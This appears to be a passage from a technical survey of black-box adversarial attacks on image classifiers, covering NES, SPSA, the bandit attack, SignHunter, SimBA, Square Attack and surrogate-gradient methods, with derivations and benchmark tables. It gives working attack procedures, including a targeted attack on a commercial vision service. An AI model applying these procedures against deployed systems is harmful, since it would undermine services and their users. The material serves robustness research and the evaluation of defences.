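Ilyas and colleagues ran PGD with the NES estimate in place of the gradient. They set $\sigma = 0.001$, about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, and used a step size of 0.01. They estimated each gradient from 50 perturbed images. According to their text, these are 25 directions and their opposites, although their pseudocode would produce 50 pairs. The median targeted attack on Inception v3 took 11,550 queries, which is exactly 231 steps of 50 queries and suggests 25 pairs.

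Those 231 steps together used about 4% as many queries as one forward-difference gradient. Ilyas and colleagues reported that their attack needed two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks. They did not compare it directly with ZOO, because the two attacks restrict the perturbation differently. ZOO used 3.9 million queries on the unusually difficult bagel photograph, about 340 times the median for their attack.

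The estimator also works when a service returns scores for only a few top classes. In that case, an attacker who starts from the original image cannot see the target class's score, so Ilyas and colleagues started from a photograph of the target class. They repeatedly moved this image as close to the original as they could while keeping the target class in the list, then used NES and PGD to raise that class's score again. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.1, the attack made Google's Cloud Vision service label a picture of skiers "dog" with a score of 91%. They describe it as the first targeted attack on that service.

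### SPSA as a test of defences

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, estimated gradients from queries even though they had the models' parameters. They suspected that several published defences left the adversarial examples in place and only made gradients useless, a fault known as gradient masking. An attack that follows the true gradient then fails, so the model looks robust. Their estimation method, SPSA, measures how the output changes over a finite distance, so it can work on a model whose true gradient is zero or undefined.

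One defence compressed each image as a JPEG file before classifying it. JPEG compression has no useful derivative, so the defence's original evaluation used adversarial examples made on the undefended model. With ImageNet photographs and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 2 out of 255, accuracy on such examples was 15%. SPSA attacked the compression and the classifier together and reduced accuracy to zero. A second defence, PixelDefend, first moves each image towards one to which a generative model assigns a higher probability. Gradients vanish when backpropagated through this long procedure. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 out of 255, accuracy was 75% under the strongest attack from the original evaluation and about 10% under SPSA.

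Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples, remained effective under SPSA. The model that Uesato and colleagues trained this way kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. Other researchers adopted SPSA as a check. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD for its strongest model. That test used batches of 8,192 samples for up to 40 steps, so it could take at least 327,680 queries per image. Someone testing their own model can make that many queries, which matters because a failed attack is evidence of robustness only if the attacker did not run out of queries.

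Uesato and colleagues also tried NES and ZOO, and thought the choice among such methods mattered little. They described all of them as orders of magnitude less efficient than attacks that can compute the gradient.

### The accuracy of an estimate

For attacks, the useful measure of accuracy is the cosine similarity between the estimate $\hat g$ and the true gradient $g$, since the length of the estimate has no effect. It is simplest to calculate for small $\sigma$ and independent directions of length 1, spread evenly over all orientations. Each measurement then gives exactly $g \cdot u_i$, and the estimate is

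$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^q (g \cdot u_i)\,u_i.$$

On average, a direction of length 1 has a squared component of $1/d$ along any fixed line, so $\mathbb{E}[(g\cdot u_i)\,u_i] = g/d$. The average overlap with the gradient is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g \cdot g] = \frac{\|g\|^2}{d}.$$

The squared length of $\hat g$ is a double sum over pairs of directions. Each of the $q$ terms that combine a direction with itself averages $\|g\|^2/d$. Each of the $q(q-1)$ terms that combine two different directions averages $\|g\|^2/d^2$, because the directions are independent. Together they give

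$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2 = \frac{\|g\|^2}{q\,d} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{q}\right)\frac{\|g\|^2}{d^2}.$$

Dividing the squared overlap by the two squared lengths gives the squared cosine:

$$\cos^2 \approx \frac{(\|g\|^2/d)^2}{\|g\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2} = \frac{q}{d + q - 1}$$

The formula is approximate because the calculation averages before dividing. It also follows from a theorem about the error of an RGF estimate, proved in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019). Directions with random-sign entries give the same result. Gaussian directions give $q/(d+q+1)$, and the difference is negligible for images.

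With $d = 268{,}203$ and $q = 50$, the squared cosine is $50/268{,}252$ and the cosine is about 0.014. The estimate is therefore almost perpendicular to the gradient, at an angle of 89.2 degrees. With 25 directions, the cosine is below 0.010.

Making the $q$ directions orthogonal would remove the overlap between them. The estimate would then be the gradient's projection onto the space they span, and its squared cosine with the gradient would average $q/d$.

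| Directions $q$, for $d = 268{,}203$ | Cosine, independent directions | Cosine, orthogonal directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 50 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.190 | 0.193 |
| 100,000 | 0.521 | 0.611 |
| 268,203 | 0.707 | 1 |

With as many directions as input values, orthogonal directions recover the gradient exactly, while independent random ones give an estimate with a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to the true gradient. With 50 directions, the difference is too small to notice, because a few random directions in such a high-dimensional space are already nearly orthogonal.

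### Finite differences are better when accuracy matters

Berahas and colleagues studied the situation in the last row of the table. Working on general optimization, they asked how many function values each method needs to bring the error of its estimate below half the length of the gradient. Standard optimization algorithms are known to converge at that accuracy.

Finite differences can meet this condition with $d$ directions if the step size is suitable and the outputs are not too noisy. So can linear interpolation, which measures $d$ arbitrary directions and solves a system of equations for the one gradient that agrees with all the measurements. The Gaussian estimator uses the same measurements less well. It only averages them, and parts of the gradient that lie along several overlapping directions count too often. Reducing $\sigma$ does not remove this error. For a linear function, its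 average square is exactly

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g - g\|^2 = \frac{d+1}{q}\,\|g\|^2,$$

so a typical error of half the gradient's length takes about $4d$ directions. In a simulation with 32 variables and 128 directions, Berahas and colleagues met the condition only about half the time.

They also compared the methods at 5,330 points on 69 standard test functions. These are their results for exact outputs and a step of $10^{-5}$:

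| Method | Queries | Share of estimates with error below half |
|---|---|---|
| Forward differences | $d+1$ | 95.1% |
| Central differences | $2d$ | 98.8% |
| Interpolation, random directions | $d+1$ | 91.4% |
| Gaussian, one-sided | $d+1$ | 6.2% |
| Gaussian, one-sided | $4d+1$ | 49.7% |
| Gaussian, one-sided | $8d+1$ | 84.0% |
| Gaussian, two-sided | $16d$ | 87.3% |

An earlier version of this work, *Linear interpolation gives better gradients than Gaussian smoothing in derivative-free optimization* (Berahas, Choromanski and colleagues, 2019), presented a bound of $2d/(\theta^2\delta)$ on the number of Gaussian directions needed, where $\theta$ is the permitted relative error and $\delta$ the permitted chance of exceeding it. The 2021 version proves the weaker result that a number of this order is sufficient. The number it proves necessary is also proportional to $d$ but much smaller. In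 some reinforcement-learning tasks, finite differences did worse than randomly chosen orthogonal directions, which Berahas and colleagues attribute to finite differences getting stuck in poor local solutions.

Finite differences are still not a good choice for an attacker. The estimates that attackers use do fall far short of Berahas and colleagues' standard. With 50 Gaussian directions on Inception v3, the error is typically 73 times as long as the gradient. But interpolation has an advantage only as $q$ approaches $d$. At 50 directions, orthogonal and independent directions give the same cosine with the true gradient, and Ilyas and colleagues proved in *Prior Convictions* that NES is close to optimal with so few directions if nothing is known about the gradient beforehand. With 268,204 queries, an attacker can take either one accurate step or thousands of poor ones.

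### Why a poor estimate is enough

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues tested how much of the gradient an attack needs. They applied one FGSM step with $\epsilon = 0.05$ to each of 1,000 random ImageNet images, using the gradient's true sign for some input values and a random sign for the rest. With the true sign for a randomly chosen 20% of the values, the step fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the images.

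The experiment set 20% of the signs correctly and the other 80% at random. Half of the random signs were right by chance, so about 60% of all signs were correct, and the cosine between the signs used and the true signs is 0.2. This estimate is poor but far better than one with a cosine of 0.014, so the experiment does not show that a single step based on 50 directions would work.

How much such a step achieves can be calculated if the loss is roughly linear within the perturbation limit. Suppose the attacker moves every value by $\epsilon$ according to the sign of a Gaussian estimate. Let $s_i = u_i \cdot g/\|g\|$, which is a standard normal variable, and let $w_i$ be the part of $u_i$ perpendicular to the gradient. Then

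$$\frac{q\,\hat g}{\|g\|} = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^q s_i^2\Big)\frac{g}{\|g\|} + \sum_{i=1}^q s_i w_i.$$

The first sum is close to $q$, so the first term contributes about $q\,g_j/\|g\|$ to entry $j$. The second term is noise with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{q}$ in each entry. The ratio of signal to noise is $\sqrt{q}\,|g_j|/\|g\|$, which is small for nearly every pixel. The probability that the estimate has the right sign is therefore only slightly above one half:

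$$P_j \approx \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{q}{2\pi}}\;\frac{|g_j|}{\|g\|}$$

A correct sign raises the loss by $\epsilon|g_j|$ and a wrong one lowers it by the same amount, so value $j$ contributes $\epsilon |g_j|(2P_j - 1)$ on average. Adding up the contributions gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{rise in loss}] \approx \epsilon\sum_{j=1}^d |g_j|\,\sqrt{\frac{2q}{\pi}}\;\frac{|g_j|}{\|g\|} = \epsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{2q}{\pi}}\;\|g\|_2.$$

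The input dimension cancels. With 50 directions and gradient entries of equal size, the attacker gets only 50.5% of the signs right, but this small advantage applies to 268,203 values, so the loss rises by about $5.6\,\epsilon\|g\|_2$. A step with entirely random signs changes the loss by about $\epsilon\|g\|_2$ and is equally likely to raise or lower it.

The geometry explains the cancellation. A larger input makes the estimate less accurate, and the cosine falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. But a step that moves every value by $\epsilon$ has an $\ell_2$ length of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, which grows by the same factor. Under a fixed $\ell_2$ limit $\epsilon_2$, the step cannot grow, and the rise is

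$$\epsilon_2\,\|g\|_2\,\sqrt{\frac{q}{d+q-1}}.$$

For Inception v3 and 50 directions, this is 1.4% of what the true gradient would achieve, and the share falls as $d$ increases. NES, the older attack in the *Prior Convictions* comparison, failed on 22.2% of images under an $\ell_\infty$ limit and 34.4% under an $\ell_2$ limit. Its successful attacks averaged 1,735 queries under the $\ell_\infty$ limit and 2,938 under the $\ell_2$ limit. These results fit the calculation but support it only weakly, because a limit in one norm has no exact equivalent in the other.

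One signed step from 50 directions still raises the loss much less than a signed step from the true gradient, which raises it by $\epsilon\|g\|_1$, where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries of $g$. That sum is at most $\sqrt{d}\,\|g\|_2$, or $518\,\|g\|_2$ here, and about $413\,\|g\|_2$ if the entries follow a normal distribution. The estimated step therefore achieves between 1.1% and 1.4% of the possible rise. An attacker would need up to about 17,000 directions to match the 20% experiment in one step.

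Attacks make up for this by taking many steps, with new directions each time. If the gradient stayed the same, averaging the estimates from all the steps would equal one estimate from all the directions. The 231 steps in a median NES attack use 5,775 pairs, which would be enough for about 12 to 15% of the possible rise. Ilyas and colleagues' attack does part of this averaging through momentum, a running average of past estimates, and it also follows the gradient as it changes. A fraction of the possible rise can be enough because a limit of 0.05 is generous. FGSM needed a limit of only 0.007, or 14% of that, on the panda photograph, though that attack was on another network and had no target class.

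The cancellation also depends on the gradient's length, which may vary with the size of the input. Suppose a service accepts larger images but averages each block of $k$ pixels into one before classifying them. Each pixel then has $1/k$ of the influence of a pixel in the smaller image, so $\|g\|_2$ falls by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. The rise from a signed step with independent noise in every pixel falls by the same factor. The attacker can undo this reduction by moving all the pixels in a block together, which leaves only one value per block to search.

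## 2018 to 2020: image structure, sign search and random search

An estimate from 50 random directions is almost perpendicular to the gradient. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues argued that an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance can do almost no better with the same number of queries. Later attacks therefore saved queries by exploiting regularities in images and networks, and some of the most efficient did not estimate the gradient at all.

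### The best estimate of an unknown gradient

Suppose an attacker measures the directional derivative along $q$ random directions. With the directions as the rows of a matrix $A$, the measurements are $y = Ag$, where $g$ is the gradient. This gives $q$ equations for $d$ unknowns, so if $q$ is smaller than $d$, infinitely many gradients fit. Minimum-norm least squares picks the shortest of them. Apart from its scale, the NES estimate differs from it by one factor:

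$$\hat g_{\text{LS}} = A^\top (AA^\top)^{-1} y, \qquad \hat g_{\text{NES}} = A^\top y$$

The extra factor corrects for overlap between the directions, which is slight when there are few of them. If their lengths are close to 1, $AA^\top$ is close to the identity matrix and the correction changes little. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-p$,

$$\hat g_{\text{LS}} \cdot g - \hat g_{\text{NES}} \cdot g \;\le\; O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{q}{d}\,\log^3\frac{q}{p}}\right)\|g\|^2.$$

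The theorem assumes exact measurements, independent Gaussian directions with an average squared length of 1, and far fewer directions than input values.

The bound is too loose to show that NES does nearly as well as least squares in real attacks. For 100 queries and $d = 300{,}000$, Ilyas and colleagues calculate a value of $1.25\,\|g\|^2$, but the difference cannot exceed $\|g\|^2$ because the least-squares estimate is a projection of the gradient. Cosine similarity gives better evidence. Least squares does as well as orthogonal directions would, and with 100 directions its cosine similarity with the true gradient is less than 0.02% higher than that of NES.

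Least squares gives the best available estimate if every orientation of the gradient is equally likely. The measurements determine the part of the gradient in the space spanned by the measured directions but give no information about the rest. Any guess about the rest is as likely to point the wrong way as the right way, so setting it to zero minimizes the expected error. Choosing later directions based on earlier measurements does not help, because the unmeasured part could still point anywhere.

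If the gradient were sparse, meaning that most of its entries were close to zero in some known basis, compressive sensing could recover it from far fewer than $d$ measurements. Ilyas and colleagues examined the gradients of Inception v3 for 5,000 ImageNet photographs in pixel, wavelet and principal component bases, and found that the gradients were not sparse in any of the three.

### Successive gradients and neighbouring pixels

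Real gradients are more likely to point in some directions than others. A prior is any information about them that an attacker has before making the current queries. Ilyas and colleagues identified two such priors.

One source of information about the gradient is the earlier steps of the same attack. Along the path of an NES attack, the true gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, averaged over 1,000 images. They remained correlated even when a single step had an $\ell_2$ length of 4, a typical limit for the whole perturbation. The attacker has only a poor estimate of the previous gradient, but if the gradient changes slowly, new measurements can refine that estimate. The basic NES attack instead starts a new estimate at every step.

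The other prior is that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar gradient entries, just as they tend to have similar values. Ilyas and colleagues replaced the gradient entries in each square tile with their average and found that the tiled gradient still pointed in much the same direction as the original.

The benefit of tiling depends on how closely the two agree. Let $k$ be the width of a tile in pixels and $c$ the cosine similarity between the gradient and its tiled version. The tiled gradient has only $d/k^2$ unknowns, so as long as $q$ is much smaller than that, an estimate from $q$ directions has a cosine with the true gradient of about

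$$c \cdot \sqrt{\frac{q}{d/k^2}} = c\,k\,\sqrt{\frac{q}{d}}.$$

Tiling therefore multiplies the cosine by $ck$. If neighbouring entries were unrelated, $c$ would be about $1/k$ and tiling would not help the attacker. With tiles 6 pixels wide and a hypothetical $c$ of 0.5, tiling triples the cosine. Without tiling, the same increase would take nine times as many queries.

### The bandit attack

To use both priors, Ilyas and colleagues borrowed a method from bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses an action and learns the loss for that action only. Their attack maintains a running guess $v$ at the gradient, with one entry per tile and colour channel. With 6-pixel tiles on Inception v3, this leaves about 7,500 unknowns instead of 268,203. Each step has four parts:

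1. Draw a random direction $u$ and form two variants of the guess, $v + \delta u$ and $v - \delta u$.
2. Enlarge both variants to the size of the image, move the image a small distance $\beta$ along each, and query the model for the two losses, $L_+$ and $L_-$.
3. Shift the guess towards the variant with the higher loss. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, with a learning rate $\eta$, the update is
$$v \leftarrow v + \eta\,\frac{L_+ - L_-}{\beta\delta}\,u.$$
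4. Move the image along the enlarged guess and project it back within the limit, as in PGD.

If the loss is linear over such short distances, $v$ cancels in the difference and the update equals $2\eta\,(g \cdot u)\,u$. So $v$ is a running sum of random-direction estimates, one per step, each measured at a slightly different image. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, a multiplicative update keeps every entry of $v$ between −1 and 1. The bandit attack moves the image after every two queries, while NES in the same experiments used 100 queries per step under the $\ell_\infty$ limit and 10 under the $\ell_2$ limit.

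Ilyas and colleagues compared the attacks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with no target class and a cap of 10,000 queries. The last column, calculated from the others, counts each failure as 10,000 queries:

| Inception v3 | Failures | Average over successes | Average on images NES fooled | Average over all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$: NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 | 3,570 |
| $\ell_\infty$: bandit, time prior only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 | 2,730 |
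| $\ell_\infty$: bandit, both priors | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 | 1,530 |
| $\ell_2$: NES | 34.4% | 2,938 | 2,938 | 5,370 |
| $\ell_2$: bandit, time prior only | 30.4% | 2,690 | 2,421 | 4,910 |
| $\ell_2$: bandit, both priors | 15.5% | 1,858 | 999 | 3,120 |

On the images that NES fooled under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, each prior saved about 500 queries. Under the $\ell_2$ limit, tiling saved nearly three times as many queries as the time prior. The text of *Prior Convictions* claims a fivefold reduction in queries under the $\ell_2$ limit, but these figures give a 2.9-fold reduction.

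The improvement did not hold for every model. On VGG16, an older network, the bandit attack failed on 17.2% of images under the $\ell_2$ limit, compared with 11.6% for NES. On the images where NES succeeded, the bandit attack needed almost as many queries as NES (1,219 against 1,244). Ilyas and colleagues had tuned both attacks on Inception v3 and kept those settings for the other networks.

### SignHunter

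Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, FGSM and PGD use only the signs of the gradient $g$. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, therefore searched for the signs directly. The derivative of the loss along a sign vector $s$ is $\sum_i s_i g_i$. Each sign contributes separately to this sum, so an attacker can flip any block of signs and keep the flip if the loss rises.

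Their attack, SignHunter, starts from a random sign vector and flips all the signs, then each half, then each quarter, and so on down to single values. For the three-feature function with gradient $(3, 2, -3)$, a search that starts with all signs positive proceeds as follows:

| Query | Flip | Signs | Derivative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | (1, 1, 1) | 2 | Starting point |
| 2 | All | (−1, −1, −1) | −2 | Undo |
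| 3 | $x_1$ | (−1, 1, 1) | −4 | Undo |
| 4 | $x_2$ and $x_3$ | (1, −1, −1) | 4 | Keep |
| 5 | $x_2$ | (1, 1, −1) | 8 | Keep |
| 6 | $x_3$ | (1, 1, 1) | 2 | Undo |

The fourth query corrects the sign of $x_3$ but makes the sign of $x_2$ wrong, and the fifth query corrects $x_2$. Flipping the features one at a time would have taken only four queries. Flipping single values also takes fewer queries on large inputs if the attacker wants every sign. For Inception v3, it takes 268,204 queries, compared with up to about 1.05 million for a full SignHunter search. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly proved that a full search does at least as well as FGSM if the finite differences are accurate, but in practice the attack relies on the large blocks it flips at the start.

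How much those blocks achieve can be calculated for a linear loss. Suppose the search has just finished the level with $m$ equal blocks, which takes $2m$ queries in total. If the starting signs are random, the sum of $s_i g_i$ over a block is approximately normal, with a standard deviation equal to the length $\|g_b\|$ of the gradient within that block. The search makes each of these sums positive, so a block contributes $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\|g_b\|$ on average. If the blocks have similar gradients, each $\|g_b\|$ is about $\|g\|_2/\sqrt{m}$, and a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ raises the loss by

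$$\epsilon \cdot m \cdot \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{\|g\|_2}{\sqrt{m}} = \epsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{2m}{\pi}}\,\|g\|_2.$$

A signed step from $m$ two-sided NES directions also takes $2m$ queries and gives exactly the same rise. Searching for signs therefore saves no queries when the gradient has no structure, which is consistent with the least-squares result. It can save queries if neighbouring values start with the same sign, because a block then acts like a tile, which helps when the gradient entries within it agree.

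Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly still reported a large improvement. With a cap of 10,000 queries, SignHunter failed 3.8 times less often than the leading earlier attacks combined and used 2.5 times fewer queries, averaged over MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and both norms. On a standard MNIST model it needed 12 queries on average, so it cannot have recovered most of the signs. Even if every query returned the exact number of wrong signs, finding all the signs would take at least $d/\log_2(d+1)$ queries, which is 82 for MNIST and about 14,900 for Inception v3.

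### SimBA

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, made no estimate of the gradient or its signs. They reasoned that when an image lies close to the boundary between two classes, an attacker need not be careful about the direction in which to cross it. Their attack, SimBA, fits in fewer than 20 lines of code:

1. Choose a direction at random from a fixed set of perpendicular directions of length 1, without repeating any.
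2. Add $\epsilon$ times the direction to the image and query the model. If the probability of the true class falls, keep the change.
3. Otherwise subtract it instead, query again, and keep that change if the probability falls.
4. If neither change helps, discard the direction and choose another.

Each update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average. Because the directions are perpendicular, no step cancels another, and the perturbation after $T$ steps has an $\ell_2$ norm of at most $\epsilon\sqrt{T}$.

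In the simplest version, each direction changes one colour value of one pixel. Another version, SimBA-DCT, uses low-frequency wave patterns from the discrete cosine transform, and these patterns change large areas smoothly. When Guo and colleagues tried random directions on one ImageNet photograph, adding or subtracting a direction lowered the true class's probability for 98% of the low-frequency patterns and 73% of the single pixels.

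On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the median untargeted attack took 944 queries with pixels and 582 with low frequencies. The median targeted attack took 7,038 and 4,854 queries, respectively. The pixel version succeeded on every targeted image, while the low-frequency version failed on about 2.5% of them after 60,000 queries. The low-frequency search space is smaller and, like ZOO's coarse grid, may contain no adversarial example for some images.

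SimBA does not fix a perturbation limit in advance. Guo and colleagues used a step of 0.2 and capped untargeted attacks at 10,000 steps, so the $\ell_2$ norm could in principle reach 20. SimBA's query counts are therefore not directly comparable with those of attacks that must stay within a tighter limit.

### Square Attack

In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) pointed out two weaknesses in SimBA. Each step changes the image only slightly, and the attack can never correct a poor step because later directions are perpendicular to earlier ones. Square Attack makes large changes that later steps can overwrite.

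Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, it begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, it moves every colour channel up or down by the full $\epsilon$, with random signs. It then repeats the following steps, using one query each time:

1. Place a square at a random position in the image.
2. Choose a random sign for each colour channel and set the perturbation throughout the square to $\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ accordingly.
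3. Query the model and keep the change if it reduces the margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. With a cap of 10,000 queries, the attack halves their area after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. Squares that start at 5% of the area of a 299 by 299 image go from 67 pixels wide to 4.

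An $\ell_2$ limit requires a different update, because enlarging one part of the perturbation means shrinking another. The attack picks two square windows, removes the perturbation from one, and uses the freed allowance to strengthen the perturbation in the other. The $\ell_2$ norm stays at the limit, apart from any clipping to valid pixel values.

Andriushchenko and colleagues reported that Square Attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than SignHunter for untargeted $\ell_\infty$ attacks on ImageNet classifiers. They also found that it could outperform white-box attacks on standard benchmarks. Gradient masking does not misdirect its search, because the search does not follow a local gradient.

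The theoretical support is weaker than for gradient estimation. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that random search on a smooth loss, without perturbation limits, reaches a point where the gradient is nearly zero. The proof assumes that a typical update has some minimum overlap with any given direction. For updates in uniformly random directions, that minimum is proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the number of queries guaranteed to be enough grows in proportion to $d$, as it does for finite differences. Square updates do not satisfy the assumption, because a checkerboard pattern, for example, cancels out within any square of even width. The convergence guarantee therefore covers only a variant of the attack.

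### Why random search can need fewer queries

The least-squares result limits how well an attacker can estimate an arbitrary gradient. But the attacker needs only one misclassified image within the perturbation limit, and can search for it without a good gradient estimate.

SimBA shows that random search gets no more information from measuring a direction than gradient estimation does. If the loss is linear, then after $T$ steps of SimBA's pixel version, the cosine similarity between its perturbation and the best direction is at most $\sqrt{T/d}$, which is also the typical value for a gradient estimate from $T$ orthogonal directions. SimBA gets slightly less from each measurement, because it uses only the sign, not the size, of the change in the model's output.

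Every query in a random search also tests a candidate adversarial example. NES queries images that differ only slightly from the current one, and these rarely succeed unless the current image is already close to the decision boundary. Square Attack's perturbation is at the size limit from the first query, whereas NES needs at least 500 queries to reach a limit of 0.05 with the settings Ilyas and colleagues used for untargeted $\ell_\infty$ attacks (100 queries per step and a step size of 0.01).

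Random search also measures the effect of a large change directly. A gradient estimate gives the slope at the current image, which may not predict the effect of changing many pixels by the full $\epsilon$.

Stripes and uniformly coloured squares, like tiles, encode prior assumptions about the network. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose the stripes and squares because convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, proved especially sensitive to them. They described SignHunter as a search on a coarse grid that becomes finer. Square Attack is more flexible because it can place a square anywhere.

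### Score-based attacks in 2025 and 2026

In recent tests of attacks that use scores but no surrogate model, Square Attack remains hard to outperform for untargeted $\ell_\infty$ attacks on standard classifiers. Under tight $\ell_2$ limits, and for targeted attacks, a newer method based on gradient estimates does better once it has a few thousand queries. The researchers who made these comparisons were testing their own attacks.

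Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, compared Square Attack and SimBA with their own method, RIBA. For each image, RIBA trains a small network on the query results to predict how well a perturbation will work. It then uses that network's gradients to improve a probability distribution from which it draws the next perturbation. After every query it makes 40 updates to the network and 120 to the distribution, which take computing time but no further queries. Krone and colleagues capped every attack at 10,000 queries and averaged over successes:

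| Model and $\ell_\infty$ limit | Attack | Success | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SimBA | 99.81% | 233 | 116 |
| | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet, 0.05 | SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 |
| | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet, 0.05 | SimBA | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 |
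| | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

RIBA's clearest win was on ResNet-18, the model on which Krone and colleagues had tuned it. On Inception v3, half of Square Attack's successes took no more than 31 queries, so the stripes and the first few large squares must have been enough for those images. Square Attack's median was more than three times as high on ViT-B/16, a transformer, which divides the image into patches instead of sliding filters across it. Krone and colleagues suggest that the stripes suit convolutional networks better. But Square Attack's average was slightly lower on ViT-B/16 than on Inception v3, so the transformer was not harder to attack overall. RIBA did better on difficult images, averaging 2,069 queries to Square Attack's 2,779 on the 5% of Inception v3 images that were hardest for each attack.

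An attack's loss function can matter as much as its search method. SimBA lowers the probability of the true class without targeting any other class, so the lost probability may spread over hundreds of classes. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) tested letting an attack run briefly, then switching it to a targeted attack on whichever wrong class was leading. The tests covered 4,500 runs on five ImageNet classifiers, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. The largest gains were on ResNet-50, where SimBA's success rate rose from 43% to 70%. Square Attack's rose from 81% to 94%, but only because Tariolle and Yger had replaced its usual margin loss with cross-entropy. The margin loss already accounts for the highest-scoring wrong class, and the switch made no difference when they used it. In a longer test on ResNet-50 with that loss, 98.7% of attacks succeeded with or without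 the switch.

The switch did not help the bandit attack, which succeeded on 25% of ResNet-50 images without it and 24% with it. Tariolle and Yger concluded that gradient estimation already gives an attack a consistent direction. The low success rate makes their conclusion hard to judge, since Ilyas and colleagues had fooled ResNet-50 on 96.6% of images in 2018. The two tests used different settings, and Tariolle and Yger allowed the bandit attack 5,000 iterations and the others 10,000.

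Gradient estimates are more competitive under $\ell_2$ limits. Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GSBA^K*, estimated the gradient at the original image from batches of 30 low-frequency perturbations and followed it until the label changed. From there, their attack moves along the boundary between the classes, estimating the gradient again at each point, to find an adversarial example closer to the original. They compared it with Square Attack on ResNet-50:

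| Attack type | $\ell_2$ limit | Query cap | Square Attack | GSBA^K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 2 | 1,000 | 50.7% | 50.4% |
| | 2 | 10,000 | 85.6% | 94.6% |
| | 1 | 10,000 | 58.1% | 76.8% |
| Targeted | 4 | 5,000 | 19.3% | 36.3% |
| | 4 | 10,000 | 35.5% | 71.6% |
| | 4 | 40,000 | 79.6% | 98.6% |

The two attacks perform equally well in the untargeted setting at 1,000 queries. GSBA^K does better as the budget grows, and its advantage is largest when the attacker wants a particular class. A randomly placed square is much more likely to weaken the correct class than to strengthen one chosen class out of a thousand, so following an estimated gradient may matter more in targeted attacks.

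Random search also works with visible marks. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) placed thin rectangles on photographs and kept those that most reduced the model's confidence. With marks set to cover about 1% of the image, it fooled the network VGG-16 on all 500 test images, with an average of 231 queries. That count is not comparable with those of the other attacks, because STROKE limits the area it covers rather than the size of the change to each pixel.

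Extra queries help much less against adversarially trained models. When Tariolle and Yger attacked a robust version of ResNet-50, the attack on most images either succeeded within 100 iterations or was still failing at the cap. Krone and colleagues tested RIBA on one of the most robust CIFAR-10 models available, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and fooled it on 18 of 100 images. PGD, with exact gradients and up to 10,000 steps, also succeeded on 18.

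## From 2019: borrowing gradients from a surrogate model

Attacks that use tiles, stripes and squares exploit what images and convolutional networks have in common. An attacker who also has a surrogate model, a classifier with known parameters trained on a similar task, can compute the surrogate's gradient at the same image and use it as a guess at the target's gradient. This guess requires no queries, but it can be badly wrong, and the attacker can't tell when it is from the surrogate alone. Since 2019, several attacks have used queries to check and correct the guess.

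A surrogate gradient can be useful even when it is a poor guess at the true gradient. An estimate from $q$ random directions has a cosine similarity of about $\sqrt{q/d}$ with the true gradient, so a surrogate gradient with cosine similarity $\alpha$ is as accurate as an estimate from about $\alpha^2 d$ random directions. On Inception v3, a surrogate gradient with a cosine similarity of 0.05 is 87 degrees from the true gradient, but it is as accurate as an estimate from about 670 random directions.

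Following the surrogate alone often fails, even with a generous perturbation limit. In *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (2020), Yang, Jiang and colleagues tested a strong transfer attack on five ImageNet classifiers, using the network ResNet-152 as the surrogate. With an $\ell_2$ limit of 16.4, the attack fooled them on 44 to 69% of images. Cheng and colleagues attribute such failures to the lack of feedback, which leaves a pure transfer attack unable to adjust when the surrogate's gradient leads to a region that the target still classifies correctly.

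### P-RGF

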